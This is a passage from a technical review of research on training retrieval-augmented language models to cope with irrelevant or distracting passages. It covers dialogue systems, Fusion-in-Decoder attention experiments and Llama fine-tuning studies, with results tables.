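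On familiar topics, noisy training raised F1 from 20.8 to 20.9 but lowered Knowledge F1 from 19.3 to 19.2. The paper reports an F1 of 20.7 for the same baseline elsewhere, so a change of 0.1 means little. On unfamiliar topics, F1 rose from 19.6 to 20.3 and Knowledge F1 from 18.3 to 18.8. The larger gain makes sense because the selector was less accurate on these topics, but it is still small compared with a 22-point difference in selection accuracy. Either the mismatch did less harm than the figures suggest, or training with this kind of noise corrected only part of it.

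The full method added a second step, in which another language model guessed a useful fact and the selector favoured candidates similar to the guess. On unfamiliar topics, human judges then found false information in about 4 replies out of 100 instead of 10, but they rated the replies less coherent and less engaging. Li and colleagues did not have people judge noisy training separately, so we don't know how much it contributed to either change.

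### Adding wrong snippets on purpose

In *GLM-Dialog*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put wrong knowledge into the training examples for a Chinese dialogue model that has 10 billion parameters and uses a web search engine. To find convincing wrong snippets, they ran a program that links names in a conversation to encyclopaedia entries, and kept the descriptions of entries it had matched with low confidence. Such matches can produce errors like the paper's example, in which the search for a question about the Hugo Award returns text about Victor Hugo.

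While learning to write the reply, the model also had to classify each snippet as useful or not, and the training objective gave both tasks equal weight. This comes close to directly training the model to recognise useful evidence, since the labels show which snippets it should have used. Once deployed, the system passes on only the top search result, so the model has to either use that result or reply without it.

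People judged replies in 100 test conversations. The full system scored 0.107 for hallucination, where lower is better, and the version without the classification task scored 0.167. But that version also lacked a later round of training on new conversations with users. A version with the classification task but without the extra round scored 0.137, so the classification task accounts for about half of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version with the same training but without the wrong snippets, so they did not measure the effect of the injected noise.

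They compared their approach with a separate classifier that decided, before the generator ran, whether the conversation needed outside knowledge. That version scored 0.217, partly because the classifier discarded knowledge that some replies needed. Giving the generator the snippet and letting it judge the snippet in context worked better.

Searching at every turn still made the system less accurate in casual conversation. When people chatted casually with the models, GLM-Dialog had a hallucination score of 0.127, compared with 0.068 for PLATO-2, a dialogue model without a search engine. On factual topics, their scores were close, at 0.134 and 0.129. GLM-Dialog's replies were more informative, and a reply that states more facts can get more of them wrong. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the search results were sometimes not relevant enough, which would mean that their training had not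 fully taught the model to ignore irrelevant results.

### When random passages make no difference

A model that ignores its passages cannot be misled by bad ones. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) showed that a leading system could almost ignore its passages without anyone noticing. They trained the system on ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with seven retrieved Wikipedia passages per question, and it topped the public leaderboard. They tested whether it used the passages by replacing them with random ones at test time.

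ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answers and accounts for word order, fell only from 24.42 to 24.20 when random passages replaced the retrieved ones. The change made little difference to human judges either. When the model chose its words less freely, they preferred the answer based on retrieved passages in 40% of comparisons and the one based on random passages in 33%, and called the rest ties. When it chose more freely, they preferred the random version by 37% to 31%.

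Neither measure is very sensitive. Copying the question five times scored 20.0 on ROUGE-L, more than some published systems, and the judges were mostly computer science students who often did not know the subject. As a third, more direct measurement, Krishna and colleagues counted how many of the nouns and numbers in each answer appeared in the retrieved passages but not in the question. The share was 34.4% when the model had those passages and 31.7% when it had random ones instead. Nearly all of the overlap would therefore have occurred without the retrieved passages, so it does not show that the model used them.

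They suggest two reasons why the model learned to disregard its passages. First, at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, so the model could rely on answers it had already learned. Second, the human answers overlapped little with the retrieved passages because Reddit users did not write them from those passages, so reading the passages did little to help the model reproduce the answers. The wizards, however, wrote their replies from the gold sentence, so a model trained on those replies benefits greatly from copying it. Whether training encourages a model to trust or ignore its passages depends on how many of them are good and how closely the target answers follow them.

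The ELI5 system would look extremely robust by the usual standard, because replacing all its evidence with noise barely lowered its performance. This result shows why tests need good passages as well as noisy ones, and Krishna and colleagues recommend swapping in random passages as a routine check.

### Gold labels are looser in dialogue

The random Wikipedia passages in that test were very unlikely to help, but in dialogue a sentence without a gold label may still be good, which makes it harder to say what counts as noise. Li and Ouyang (2024), in *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?*, compared Wizard of Wikipedia with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They gave three models without fine-tuning either no knowledge, all the candidate sentences, or only the gold ones. The table shows F1 from 0 to 100.

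| Model | Wizard, none | Wizard, all | Wizard, gold | HotpotQA, none | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.0 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 43.7 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 24.8 | 27.8 | 29.8 | 54.5 | 67.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3 | 23.3 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 15.1 | 62.7 |

In the dialogue task, only about one candidate sentence in 67 is gold, yet every model does better with the whole set than with no retrieved text. But on HotpotQA, giving Mistral the whole set makes it do much worse than giving it nothing, even though the set contains all the evidence needed to answer.

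Li and Ouyang then gave GPT-4o-mini one candidate sentence at a time. On HotpotQA, 70% of the sentences led to an answer with an F1 of zero, and about 20% led to a correct one. In the dialogue task, scores varied widely, which they take as evidence that unlabelled sentences often contribute something. This variation alone is weak evidence, because a conversational reply shares some words with almost any other, and GPT-4o-mini scored 20.0 with no knowledge. Li and Ouyang's other experiments strengthen the case, because supplying mostly unlabelled sentences lowered performance below the no-knowledge level on HotpotQA but not on dialogue.

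They also deliberately made the HotpotQA labels incomplete by removing one sentence per question from the gold set. A selector that followed the remaining labels perfectly then did worse than no selection, because it discarded a fact that the answer needed. A dialogue system that learns to treat the wizard's choice as the only good sentence can fail in the same way. Incomplete labels also make the 68.1% in Li and colleagues' test harder to interpret, since some selections counted as misses may have been good enough for a sensible reply.

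### Dialogue systems in 2025

*Entriever* (2025), a paper on retrieval for dialogue, still describes a system that learns from annotated knowledge and then replies from retrieved knowledge. In *Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead trained their system on the retriever's output, so that training would match use. They worked with about 3,000 real customer-service conversations from a mobile phone company, a dataset for which an earlier system had learned from annotated knowledge. They report that switching to retrieved knowledge brought "some improvement".

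Cai and colleagues mainly compared fine-tuning with prompting. A fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave customers the requested information in 14.5% of cases. The much larger GPT-3.5 did so in 5.9%, using the same retriever and five example conversations in its prompt. Without retrieved knowledge, the fine-tuned GPT-2 succeeded in only 1.1% of cases, so most of its success depended on what it retrieved. The retriever's poor accuracy helps explain the low scores, since it ranked the right product entry first in 4.9% of searches and among the top 20 in 39.8%. The comparison shows that a small model can learn to use very noisy results in one narrow domain. But the two systems differed in both model and training, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from learning to recognise good evidence and how much from learning the company's vocabulary. Later work on question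 answering varied the share of relevant passages in training while keeping everything else fixed, but none of these dialogue studies did.

In a conversation, a system's earlier replies become part of its input, which adds a source of noise that single questions lack. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of long factual answers in multi-turn conversations, includes an experiment in which weaker models continued from a history written by GPT-4o instead of their own. Their answers became significantly more factual. Adding noise to the history made answers less accurate and wordier, and false statements on the right topic were especially harmful. As with the gold sentence, training on the wizard conversations differs from use. People wrote every earlier turn in the training data, but a deployed system has to continue from its own replies, including any mistakes.

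## A controlled test of the share of relevant passages in training

*Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada, 2023) varied the share of relevant passages in training while keeping the questions and the number of passages the same. Earlier experiments had changed the number and the share together. For example, *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) trained models on the top 5 to 100 search results and tested them all with 100. The model trained with 5 scored 37.8 EM on Natural Questions, and the one trained with 100 scored 46.5. Retrieving more passages usually lowers the share that is relevant, so either the number or the share could explain the difference.

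### How Fusion-in-Decoder reads its passages

Both papers use Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a design that Izacard and Grave introduced and that the FiD-RAG dialogue model also uses. The encoder reads each passage separately, together with the passage's title and the question. The decoder then attends to the encoder's output for all the passages at once (cross-attention) as it writes the answer.

Encoding each passage separately makes long inputs practical, because the encoder's computation grows in proportion to the number of passages. If the encoder read them as one long text, its computation would grow with the square of the length. Separate encoding also makes FiD convenient for this experiment because the order of the passages has no effect on the answer, so position cannot distort the results as it did for Llama 2. Only the decoder combines the passages, so its cross-attention shows how the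 model divides its attention between them.

### Deciding which passages are relevant

Akimoto and colleagues took the top 100 passages for each question from the retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues had trained. They counted a passage as relevant if it contained a reference answer and two differently trained versions of FiD, a question-answering model, could each produce a reference answer from that passage alone. Neither version had seen the question in training.

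Passages without a reference answer counted as irrelevant. The researchers discarded passages that contained an answer but failed the check, such as a cast list that mentions Lando Calrissian without saying he owned the Falcon. Since the irrelevant passages also came from the top 100, most were probably distracting rather than random.

For Natural Questions, the researchers kept only questions with at least 3 relevant and 64 irrelevant passages, so they could build every condition from the same questions. This left 20,728 questions for training and 2,589 for testing. These questions are easier than average because the retriever found several good passages for each and FiD could already answer from them. The scores below reach 93 EM, whereas FiD of the same size scored 48.2 on the full Natural Questions test.

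The researchers drew new passages at every training step, so the model could not memorise a fixed set. They trained three models per condition and tested each on five samples of passages.

### Results with ten passages

The table shows average EM on Natural Questions. Every question came with ten passages, in training and in testing.

| Relevant passages in training | Tested with 1 relevant | Tested with 2 relevant | Tested with 3 relevant |
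|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 69.8 | 82.9 | 88.6 |
| 2 of 10 | 65.0 | 85.5 | 92.2 |
| 3 of 10 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 93.0 |
| Equal mixture of the three | 68.3 | 84.6 | 90.7 |

Each of the three models trained on a single share of relevant passages outperforms the other two on the test with that same share. Akimoto and colleagues call this overfitting to context quality, meaning that the model learns habits that suit the share it trained on and work less well with others.

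A mismatch between training and test lowers scores more when the training data is the cleaner of the two. Compared with training on 1 relevant passage, training on 3 lowers the score by 15.9 points on the noisy test and raises it by only 4.4 on the clean one. If a developer expects some questions to come with 3 relevant passages and the rest with 1, training on 3 gives a higher overall score only when more than 78% of questions come with 3.

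Part of this asymmetry comes from the scale, since a model that already scores 88.6 has little room to improve. In relative terms, each model is about equally bad at the other's task. The cleaner-trained model makes 53% more errors than the noisier-trained one on the noisy test, and the noisier-trained model makes 63% more errors than the cleaner-trained one on the clean test. The difference in points still matters more to users, who see more wrong answers when retrieval is poor.

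Mixed training comes within 1.5 points of the best score on the noisy test and 2.3 on the clean one. It averages 81.2 over the three tests, but always training with 2 relevant passages averages 80.9, so most of the mixture's benefit seems to come from avoiding the clean extreme, and little from variety. Akimoto and colleagues conclude that models also overfit to the distribution of shares, partly because the three-way mixture did best on a test with the same mixture. This part of the evidence is weak, because two other mixtures scored 81.0 and 81.1 on that test.

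### More extreme training

The costs grow when training and testing differ more. The next table adds conditions with 60 passages, again on Natural Questions.

| Relevant passages in training | Tested with 3 of 10 | Tested with 1 of 10 | Tested with 3 of 60 | Tested with 1 of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 93.0 | 53.9 | 48.0 | 10.6 |
| 1 of 10 | 88.6 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 45.5 |
| 3 of 60 | 87.6 | 67.8 | 74.8 | 49.2 |
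| 1 of 60 | 77.4 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 55.9 |

The model with the cleanest training almost always fails when it has to find one relevant passage among 60. But the model trained with one relevant passage among 60 scores 77.4 on the cleanest test, 15.6 points below the best model, so adding ever more noise to the training data is not a safe default.

On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the researchers also trained a model only on relevant passages (gold-only training), ten per question. When only one of the ten test passages was relevant, this model scored 18.0, while a model trained with one relevant passage in ten scored 70.9. When all ten were relevant, the gold-only model scored 98.8 and the other model 99.2. Gold-only training lowered the score by 53 points on noisy input without raising it on clean input, although a test with ten relevant passages is so easy that it left little room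 for improvement.

The TriviaQA results also give less support to the idea that matching training to test is always best. With 25 passages, training with 2 relevant ones, the noisiest of the three settings, did at least as well as training with 5 or 10 in every test, including those with 5 and 10 relevant passages. It also did better than training on a mixture of the three.

### Share or number?

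Akimoto and colleagues conclude that the share of relevant passages in training matters much more than the total number of passages. Some pairs of conditions support this conclusion well. For example, models trained with 1 relevant passage in 10 (10%) and 2 in 25 (8%) scored 45.5 and 45.7 when tested with 1 in 60.

Other results fit less well. A model trained on Natural Questions with 1 relevant passage out of 2 scored 48.2 when it had to find one relevant passage among 21, but a model trained with the same share, 2 out of 4, scored only 20.7. Akimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the number of passages matters more when training sets are small and clean, and suggest that labelling errors may distort the true share more in small sets.

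Repetition could also explain it. When two passages both name Lando Calrissian, a model can learn to pick a name that occurs twice, and this shortcut fails when only one passage contains the answer. The main experiment has the same problem, because going from 1 to 3 relevant passages out of 10 raises their share but also repeats the answer. A test with a fixed number of passages cannot separate the effect of the share from the effect of repetition.

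### What happens to attention

The researchers then examined how the models select passages. They measured cross-attention when the decoder produces the first token of its answer, and summed the weights for each passage in each of the decoder's 12 layers. They compared the models trained on 1, 2 and 3 relevant passages out of 10.

If attention were uniform, 3 relevant passages among 60 would receive 5% of it. In the first layer, all three models are close to this, at 5.3% to 5.5%. In layer 9, the model trained on 3 relevant passages gives them 11.3%, the one trained on 2 gives them 15.1%, and the one trained on 1 gives them 21.8%. An average relevant passage receives about 2.4 times as much attention as an average irrelevant one after the cleanest training (3 relevant passages), and 5.3 times as much after the noisiest (1 relevant passage). The pattern is similar but weaker with 3 relevant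 passages among 10, where uniform attention would give them 30% and the shares in layer 9 run from 47.4% to 56.3%.

The noisier training seems to have taught the model some ability to select relevant passages, because a model that had only learned to rely less on every passage would have no reason to shift its attention towards the relevant ones. This selectivity may also explain the loss on clean input, since a very selective model can overlook useful passages when several are available. But the attention measurement covers a single token and shows only a correlation with accuracy.

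To test whether attention affects the answers, Akimoto and colleagues changed it directly while the models were running. In every layer, they fixed the ratio of attention between a relevant and an irrelevant passage at 1 to *r*. With n⁺ relevant and n⁻ irrelevant passages, each relevant passage receives

1 / (n⁺ + r·n⁻),

and each irrelevant one receives *r* times as much. The weights within a passage keep their original proportions. At *r* = 1, the model attends equally to all passages, and at *r* = 0, it ignores the irrelevant ones. At *r* = 0.1, 3 relevant passages among 60 receive 34% of the attention in total.

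This intervention reduced the differences in accuracy between the models, with both 10 and 60 passages, which supports the view that attention causes part of the overfitting. But the evidence from *r* = 0 is weaker than it looks. FiD encodes passages separately, so ignoring a passage in every layer is almost the same as deleting it, and any reasonable model should do well when only relevant passages remain. The intervention also requires knowing which passages are relevant, so it is not a practical remedy.

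### Correcting attention without retraining

The remedy that Akimoto and colleagues propose needs no relevance labels for the individual passages. It makes attention more or less selective with a single number, the temperature *T*. If passage *i* originally receives a total weight cᵢ in some layer, its new weight is

wᵢ = cᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ cⱼ^(1/T).

A temperature above 1 evens out the weights, and one below 1 exaggerates the differences. Suppose the cleaner-trained model gives each relevant passage 2.4 times the attention of an irrelevant one. At *T* = 0.5, the ratio is squared and becomes 5.9. With 3 relevant passages among 60, their total share would rise from 11.3% to about 24%, slightly above that of the noisiest-trained model. (This assumes equal attention within each group of passages, which real models don't have.)

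The researchers tested seven temperatures from 0.125 to 8 on half of the test questions, applied the one with the best EM to the other half, then swapped the halves. Every test had 3 relevant passages among 10, 25 or 60. The correction improved models whose training had been cleaner or noisier than the test, and it narrowed but did not close the gaps between models. The best temperature was higher for models with noisier training, as one would expect if those models had become too selective. Akimoto and colleagues show these gains in charts, without a table of exact scores.

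A developer would still need questions with known answers from the new setting to choose the temperature. The same temperature also applies to every question, although the quality of real search results varies between questions. The correction can only strengthen or weaken the model's existing preferences, so if the model attends most to a distracting passage, a lower temperature makes the mistake worse.

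### How far the results reach

All of these models start from T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters, and produce short answers that appear in the passages. Akimoto and colleagues warn that results may differ for larger models, other architectures and other tasks. On Natural Questions, 70% of the passages are irrelevant even in the clean condition with ten passages, so those results compare degrees of noise. Only the TriviaQA results include gold-only training. Every question also came with at least one relevant passage, so the experiments do not show whether training on noise would teach models to fall back on stored knowledge or abstain when all their passages are useless.

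Nobody appears to have repeated the full test on a current architecture. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained it on a gold document with varying numbers of distracting documents and tested it on the top three search results. Training on the gold document alone often gave worse results than including distracting documents. The best number of distracting documents was three for Natural Questions and one for HotpotQA, but each added document changed both the number of documents and the share that was relevant.

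A newer experiment partly contradicts the advice to match training to use. In *RAG-RL*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favours those with higher rewards. They trained one version only on the full set of distracting passages, as in the noisy test. They gave another almost clean passages for half of its examples and the full set for the rest. On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, the second version scored higher than the first both on the noisy test (47.2 F1 against 40.9) and with only gold passages (65.1 against 54.6). If the models had overfitted to their training conditions, the first version should have scored higher on the noisy test.

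Huang and colleagues suggest that easy examples teach the model to cite its evidence more quickly because it has fewer passages to search. The advantage persisted when they enlarged the MuSiQue training set from 5,000 to 19,900 examples, so a shortage of data is less likely to explain it. However, they did not train a model on only clean examples, and their clean examples were also shorter, so the experiment cannot show the trade-off that Akimoto and colleagues measured.

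Training on noise does seem to help larger models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes a test in which irrelevant documents lowered scores by 30–40% relative to no documents. After training on question-answer examples with irrelevant context, the drop was 10%. This comparison did not vary the share of relevant passages, and it does not show whether the training lowers scores on input without irrelevant documents.

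*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) varied the share of distracting passages only at test time, using Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3-Next. The input had a fixed length, up to 128,000 tokens, and always included one gold passage. Accuracy fell most when the first distracting passages were added. For Qwen2.5 on Natural Questions, replacing the first 10% of harmless filler with distracting passages caused 58% of the total drop in accuracy. If noise in training has a similarly uneven effect, the difference between no noise and a little noise could matter more than the exact proportion, but nobody has tested this.

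*Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (Liu, Lin and Liu, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that ordinary fine-tuning makes it hard to filter out noise without harming the model's reasoning. Fine-tuning adds an adjustment to each attention score. This adjustment has to be strongly negative for irrelevant tokens to filter them out, but nearly the same for all relevant tokens to preserve the model's reasoning. The paper argues that a single linear update struggles to do both. Its proposed method passes the adjustment through a nonlinear function that separates the two groups more sharply and flattens differences among moderately relevant tokens. Unlike the temperature correction, this requires training. The FiD results fit the idea of a trade-off, but they also show that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model much more selective, with a loss of a few points when the training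 noise is moderate.

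## Fine-tuning Llama models on gold, retrieved and mixed passages

Every question in the FiD experiments came with at least one relevant passage, so those models never had to answer from stored knowledge alone. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with passages that were sometimes useless.

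### When retrieval lowers accuracy

They first tested the model without fine-tuning on five datasets, using a prompt with a few worked examples. Natural Questions has questions about single facts. 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle have questions that require combining facts, such as finding the top speed of the third fastest bird. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that need unstated steps ("Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros?"), and Fermi has questions that need rough estimates. On multi-step questions, the model writes intermediate questions and the system searches again for each one.

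The passage was either Google's top result from Wikipedia, the lowest-ranked result that Google returned (usually the ninth or tenth), or the top result for a different question, which serves as a random passage. The table shows scores from 0 to 100. The "filtered" columns show scores with a remedy described below.

| Dataset | No passage | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random | Random, filtered |
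|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

Even the top result lowered scores on StrategyQA and Fermi, where a single page seldom states the answer. Random passages lowered scores on all five datasets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model given random passages failed to reach a final answer for 37% of the questions, usually because it kept repeating itself. Part of the loss therefore comes from the model failing to complete the procedure, rather than from relying on what it read.

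Yoran and colleagues also read 240 cases in which the model had answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with one, and judged that retrieval had caused the error in 73% of them. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of the cases with low-ranked passages but only 37% of those with random ones. Copying therefore explains most of the errors with low-ranked passages, but random passages often led the model to a wrong answer they did not contain.

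The worked examples in the prompt also affected the results. With random passages, the average score was 25.2 when each example included a top search result and 35.0 when the examples had no passages. A few examples with good passages seem to have made the model more likely to rely on whatever passage it received, as gold-only training might.

### Checking whether the passage supports the answer

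One remedy doesn't require training the generator. The generator answers twice, once with the passage and once from stored knowledge alone. A separate model with 407 million parameters then estimates the probability that the passage entails the question and answer together, meaning that they follow from it. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps the answer based on the passage. Otherwise, it uses the other answer. On multi-step questions, the intermediate answers must also pass this test.

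The filter removes almost all the harm from random passages, but also much of the benefit of good ones. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the top result raised the score by 21.1 points without the filter and by only 7.0 with it. The filter gave 83% of the answers on this dataset an entailment probability below one third, although retrieval had improved accuracy on those questions by 12 points.

Yoran and colleagues examined 25 correct answers per dataset that had low entailment scores. In about half of the cases, the filter was wrong because the passage did entail the answer. In at least a third of the others, the answer or the intermediate steps were correct but did not follow directly from the passage, which may mean that the model had combined the passage with stored knowledge. For example, the filter would reject the correct answer "Lando Calrissian" if the passage said only that Han Solo won the Falcon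 from the man who later ran Cloud City. But it would accept the wrong answer "Jabba the Hutt" from the false passage, because that passage fully supports it.

### A thousand training questions

Yoran and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on three of the datasets. For Natural Questions, they used 1,000 questions and gave each one the top result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability.

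They left out questions that GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, could not answer without a passage, to avoid training Llama 2 to make up answers. This also made the training set unusually favourable to answering from memory, although Llama 2 may not have stored everything that the larger model had.

Multi-step questions also needed intermediate questions and answers, which GPT-3 wrote. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, the researchers kept those that agreed with the dataset's intermediate answers. For StrategyQA, they kept a question only if five attempts all led to the correct answer. This left about 500 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 400 from StrategyQA, and they split each set into roughly 1,500 training examples.

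The next table gives averages over the three datasets. The untrained model's worked examples included top-ranked and low-ranked results, except in the test without passages.

| Passages in training | Tested with none | Top result | Low-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.4 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 30.7 |
| None | 48.7 | 58.2 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Top result only | – | 60.7 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
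| Top, low-ranked and random | – | 60.9 | 50.5 | 48.4 |

With random passages, the model trained on mixed passages scores 48.4, almost the same as a model trained and tested without passages (48.7). A small training set was therefore enough to make the model fall back on its stored knowledge again. Yoran and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set, so it is unclear whether a few hundred questions would have worked as well, or whether more would have helped.

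Much of the improvement did not require training on noisy passages. The untrained model lost 11.7 points when it received random passages, but the model trained without passages lost only 2.7. Training on the task alone seems to have made the model much more robust to random passages.

Mixed training beats training on top results by 0.2 points when the test passages are top results and by 0.4 when they are low-ranked. These leads are too small to mean much with 500 test questions per dataset. When the test passages are random, the lead is 3.2 points, and mixed training is ahead on all three datasets.

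Training on top search results therefore provides most of the benefit of mixed training when the system will answer from ordinary search results. Compared with training without passages, it gains 2.5 points when the model is tested on top results and 1.9 on low-ranked ones, while mixed training gains 2.7 and 2.4. The difference is probably small because top results already contain noise. On Natural Questions, the entailment filter was confident about only 54.6% of the answers based on them, so training on top results is itself a form of mixed training. Adding random passages mainly helps when the search fails completely.

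The low-ranked test is a weaker measure of the fallback than it seems, because some of the low-ranked results must have contained useful evidence. The model with mixed training scored 50.5 on it, higher than the 48.7 for no passages.

The training only partly carried over to new datasets. After mixed training on 2WikiMultiHopQA and StrategyQA, the model scored 43.6 on Bamboogle with random passages, far above the 29.8 scored by the model trained without passages. But the untrained model scored 47.4 with no passage. With top results, the untrained model scored 68.0 when its worked examples had no passages, compared with 64.7 for the trained model. Bamboogle has only 120 questions, so these comparisons are rough.

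### Varying the share of distracting passages

Shen and colleagues separated the two abilities more cleanly by testing every model with gold passages, with distracting passages and with none. They trained two Llama 2 chat models and three Vicuna models, which are versions of Llama adapted for conversation, with between 7 and 33 billion parameters. They used five datasets:

- AmbigQA, a version of Natural Questions with the ambiguities removed
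- ePQA, questions about Amazon products
- MuSiQue, questions that require several passages
- SciQ, science questions based on textbooks
- TopiOCQA, questions within a conversation

Each dataset supplied about 3,000 questions for training and 200 for testing. The researchers chose each distracting passage by retrieving the top ten passages and taking the one that shared the fewest words with the answer. In training, 0%, 20% or 50% of the examples had distracting passages instead of gold ones. Each example had only one kind of passage, whereas FiD was always given relevant and irrelevant passages together.

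Shen and colleagues told the models in the prompt that the context might not help, and to use their own knowledge if it didn't. They scored the replies by recall, which agreed with human judgements of 500 replies better than the other measures they tried.

The tables below show averages over the five models, with training that updates all parameters. The first one is for tests with gold passages.

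| Dataset | Untrained | 0% distracting | 20% distracting | 50% distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 71.6 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 74.8 |
| ePQA | 57.7 | 80.0 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| MuSiQue | 40.7 | 48.0 | 53.4 | 50.7 |
| SciQ | 67.7 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 81.3 |
| TopiOCQA | 35.5 | 68.7 | 67.8 | 67.8 |

The second is for tests with distracting passages. Its last column shows models trained and tested without passages, which represent the ideal fallback.

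| Dataset | Untrained | 0% distracting | 20% distracting | 50% distracting | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 36.0 | 15.2 | 38.2 | 41.6 | 45.6 |
| ePQA | 43.7 | 42.2 | 49.5 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| MuSiQue | 8.9 | 5.6 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| SciQ | 43.2 | 30.5 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 59.3 |
| TopiOCQA | 23.1 | 22.8 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning on only gold passages (0% distracting) raises scores with gold passages on every dataset, but it can greatly lower scores with distracting ones. On AmbigQA, the score rises by 4 points with gold passages and falls by about 21 with distracting ones. The drop is small on ePQA and TopiOCQA, where the models already did poorly with distracting passages before fine-tuning.

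Training with noise repairs this damage, and 20% noise gives between 70% and 93% of the improvement that 50% gives. At 50%, the models come within about 4 points of the ideal fallback on AmbigQA and SciQ and almost reach it on ePQA.

The ePQA result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score near 53 mostly reflects guessing. Most of the questions have yes/no answers, and the models know little about individual products. The averages also obscure a difference between model families. On AmbigQA and SciQ, the 13- and 33-billion-parameter Vicuna models end up within 2.4 points of the ideal, but both Llama 2 models remain about 7 points below it.

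Shen and colleagues conclude that noise in training does not harm the use of gold passages. The averages support this, but the MuSiQue results are less clear. With gold passages, all three Vicuna models scored 1.5 to 5 points lower on MuSiQue after training with 50% noise than after gold-only training. The average still rose because the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 32.7 after gold-only training and 51.4 after training with noise. Its gold-only training run had probably gone wrong, since it had scored 43.6 without any training. With 200 test questions, a loss of two or three points for any one model would be hard to detect.

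The researchers also tried LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They report that LoRA protects the fallback better during gold-only training. On AmbigQA, the advantage is substantial for only two of the five models, and one of those, the largest Vicuna, scores 53.25 with distracting passages, exactly as it did before training. For each model, the researchers tried about a dozen learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, and kept the best result. For the largest Vicuna, they may have picked a rate so low that the model hardly changed.

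### Do the models judge relevance?

Shen and colleagues infer that models can learn to handle relevant and irrelevant passages implicitly, from correct answers alone, and that a separate step for judging relevance can be unnecessary. Their scores rule out one simpler explanation, that the models just learned to rely less on every passage. Suppose a model used its passage at random for a fraction *r* of the AmbigQA questions, with the accuracy of the gold-only models, and otherwise answered from memory. To score 41.6 with distracting passages, it would need

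45.6 − *r* × (45.6 − 15.2) = 41.6, so *r* ≈ 0.13.

It would then score only about 50 with gold passages, but the trained models score 74.8, so they must be using good and bad passages differently.

However, a model could do that without examining the passage, by answering from memory when it is confident and copying from the passage when it is not. If the question is who owned the Falcon before Han Solo, a model that has memorised the answer, Calrissian, would give it with any passage. A model that has not would copy the right name from a gold passage and a wrong one from a distracting passage, but it would probably have been wrong without the distracting passage too. Averaged over many questions, this rule would give high scores with gold passages and scores close to the no-passage level with distracting ones, which is the pattern in the tables. A test would need gold passages that contradict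 what the model has memorised, for example because a fact has changed since training. A model that answers from memory first would then give the outdated answer.

Another simple rule is to copy from a passage whose wording closely matches the question. In Shen and colleagues' SciQ example, the question is what we call a change that releases heat, and the gold passage contains the same sentence with the answer filled in. A model can find the answer by matching words. The distracting passages seldom match the question this closely, because the researchers chose them for their lack of overlap with the answer.

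Llama 2 and Vicuna already tend to favour text that appears relevant to the question. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of real web paragraphs that supported opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They measured how often the models gave each paragraph's answer. Adding a line saying that the text was about the question made the models give that paragraph's answer substantially more often. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone had no effect or a negative one. Wan and colleagues did not fine-tune these models and told them to use only the supplied text, so the results do not show which rule Shen and colleagues' models learned. But training could have strengthened this existing preference instead of teaching the models to weigh evidence.

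The formula for the ideal generator also requires the model to answer each question as it would have without the passage, so equal average accuracy is not enough. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, show that accuracy on individual questions can change far more than the average. They placed about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before benchmark questions and sampled 20 answers per question with the added text and 20 without it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the average accuracy of Mistral Large 3 fell by only 1.8 points. But on the tenth of the questions that suffered most, it fell by 51.6 points, even after a correction for chance variation, while other questions became easier. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell less, by 0.9 points on average and 11.0 points on the worst tenth.

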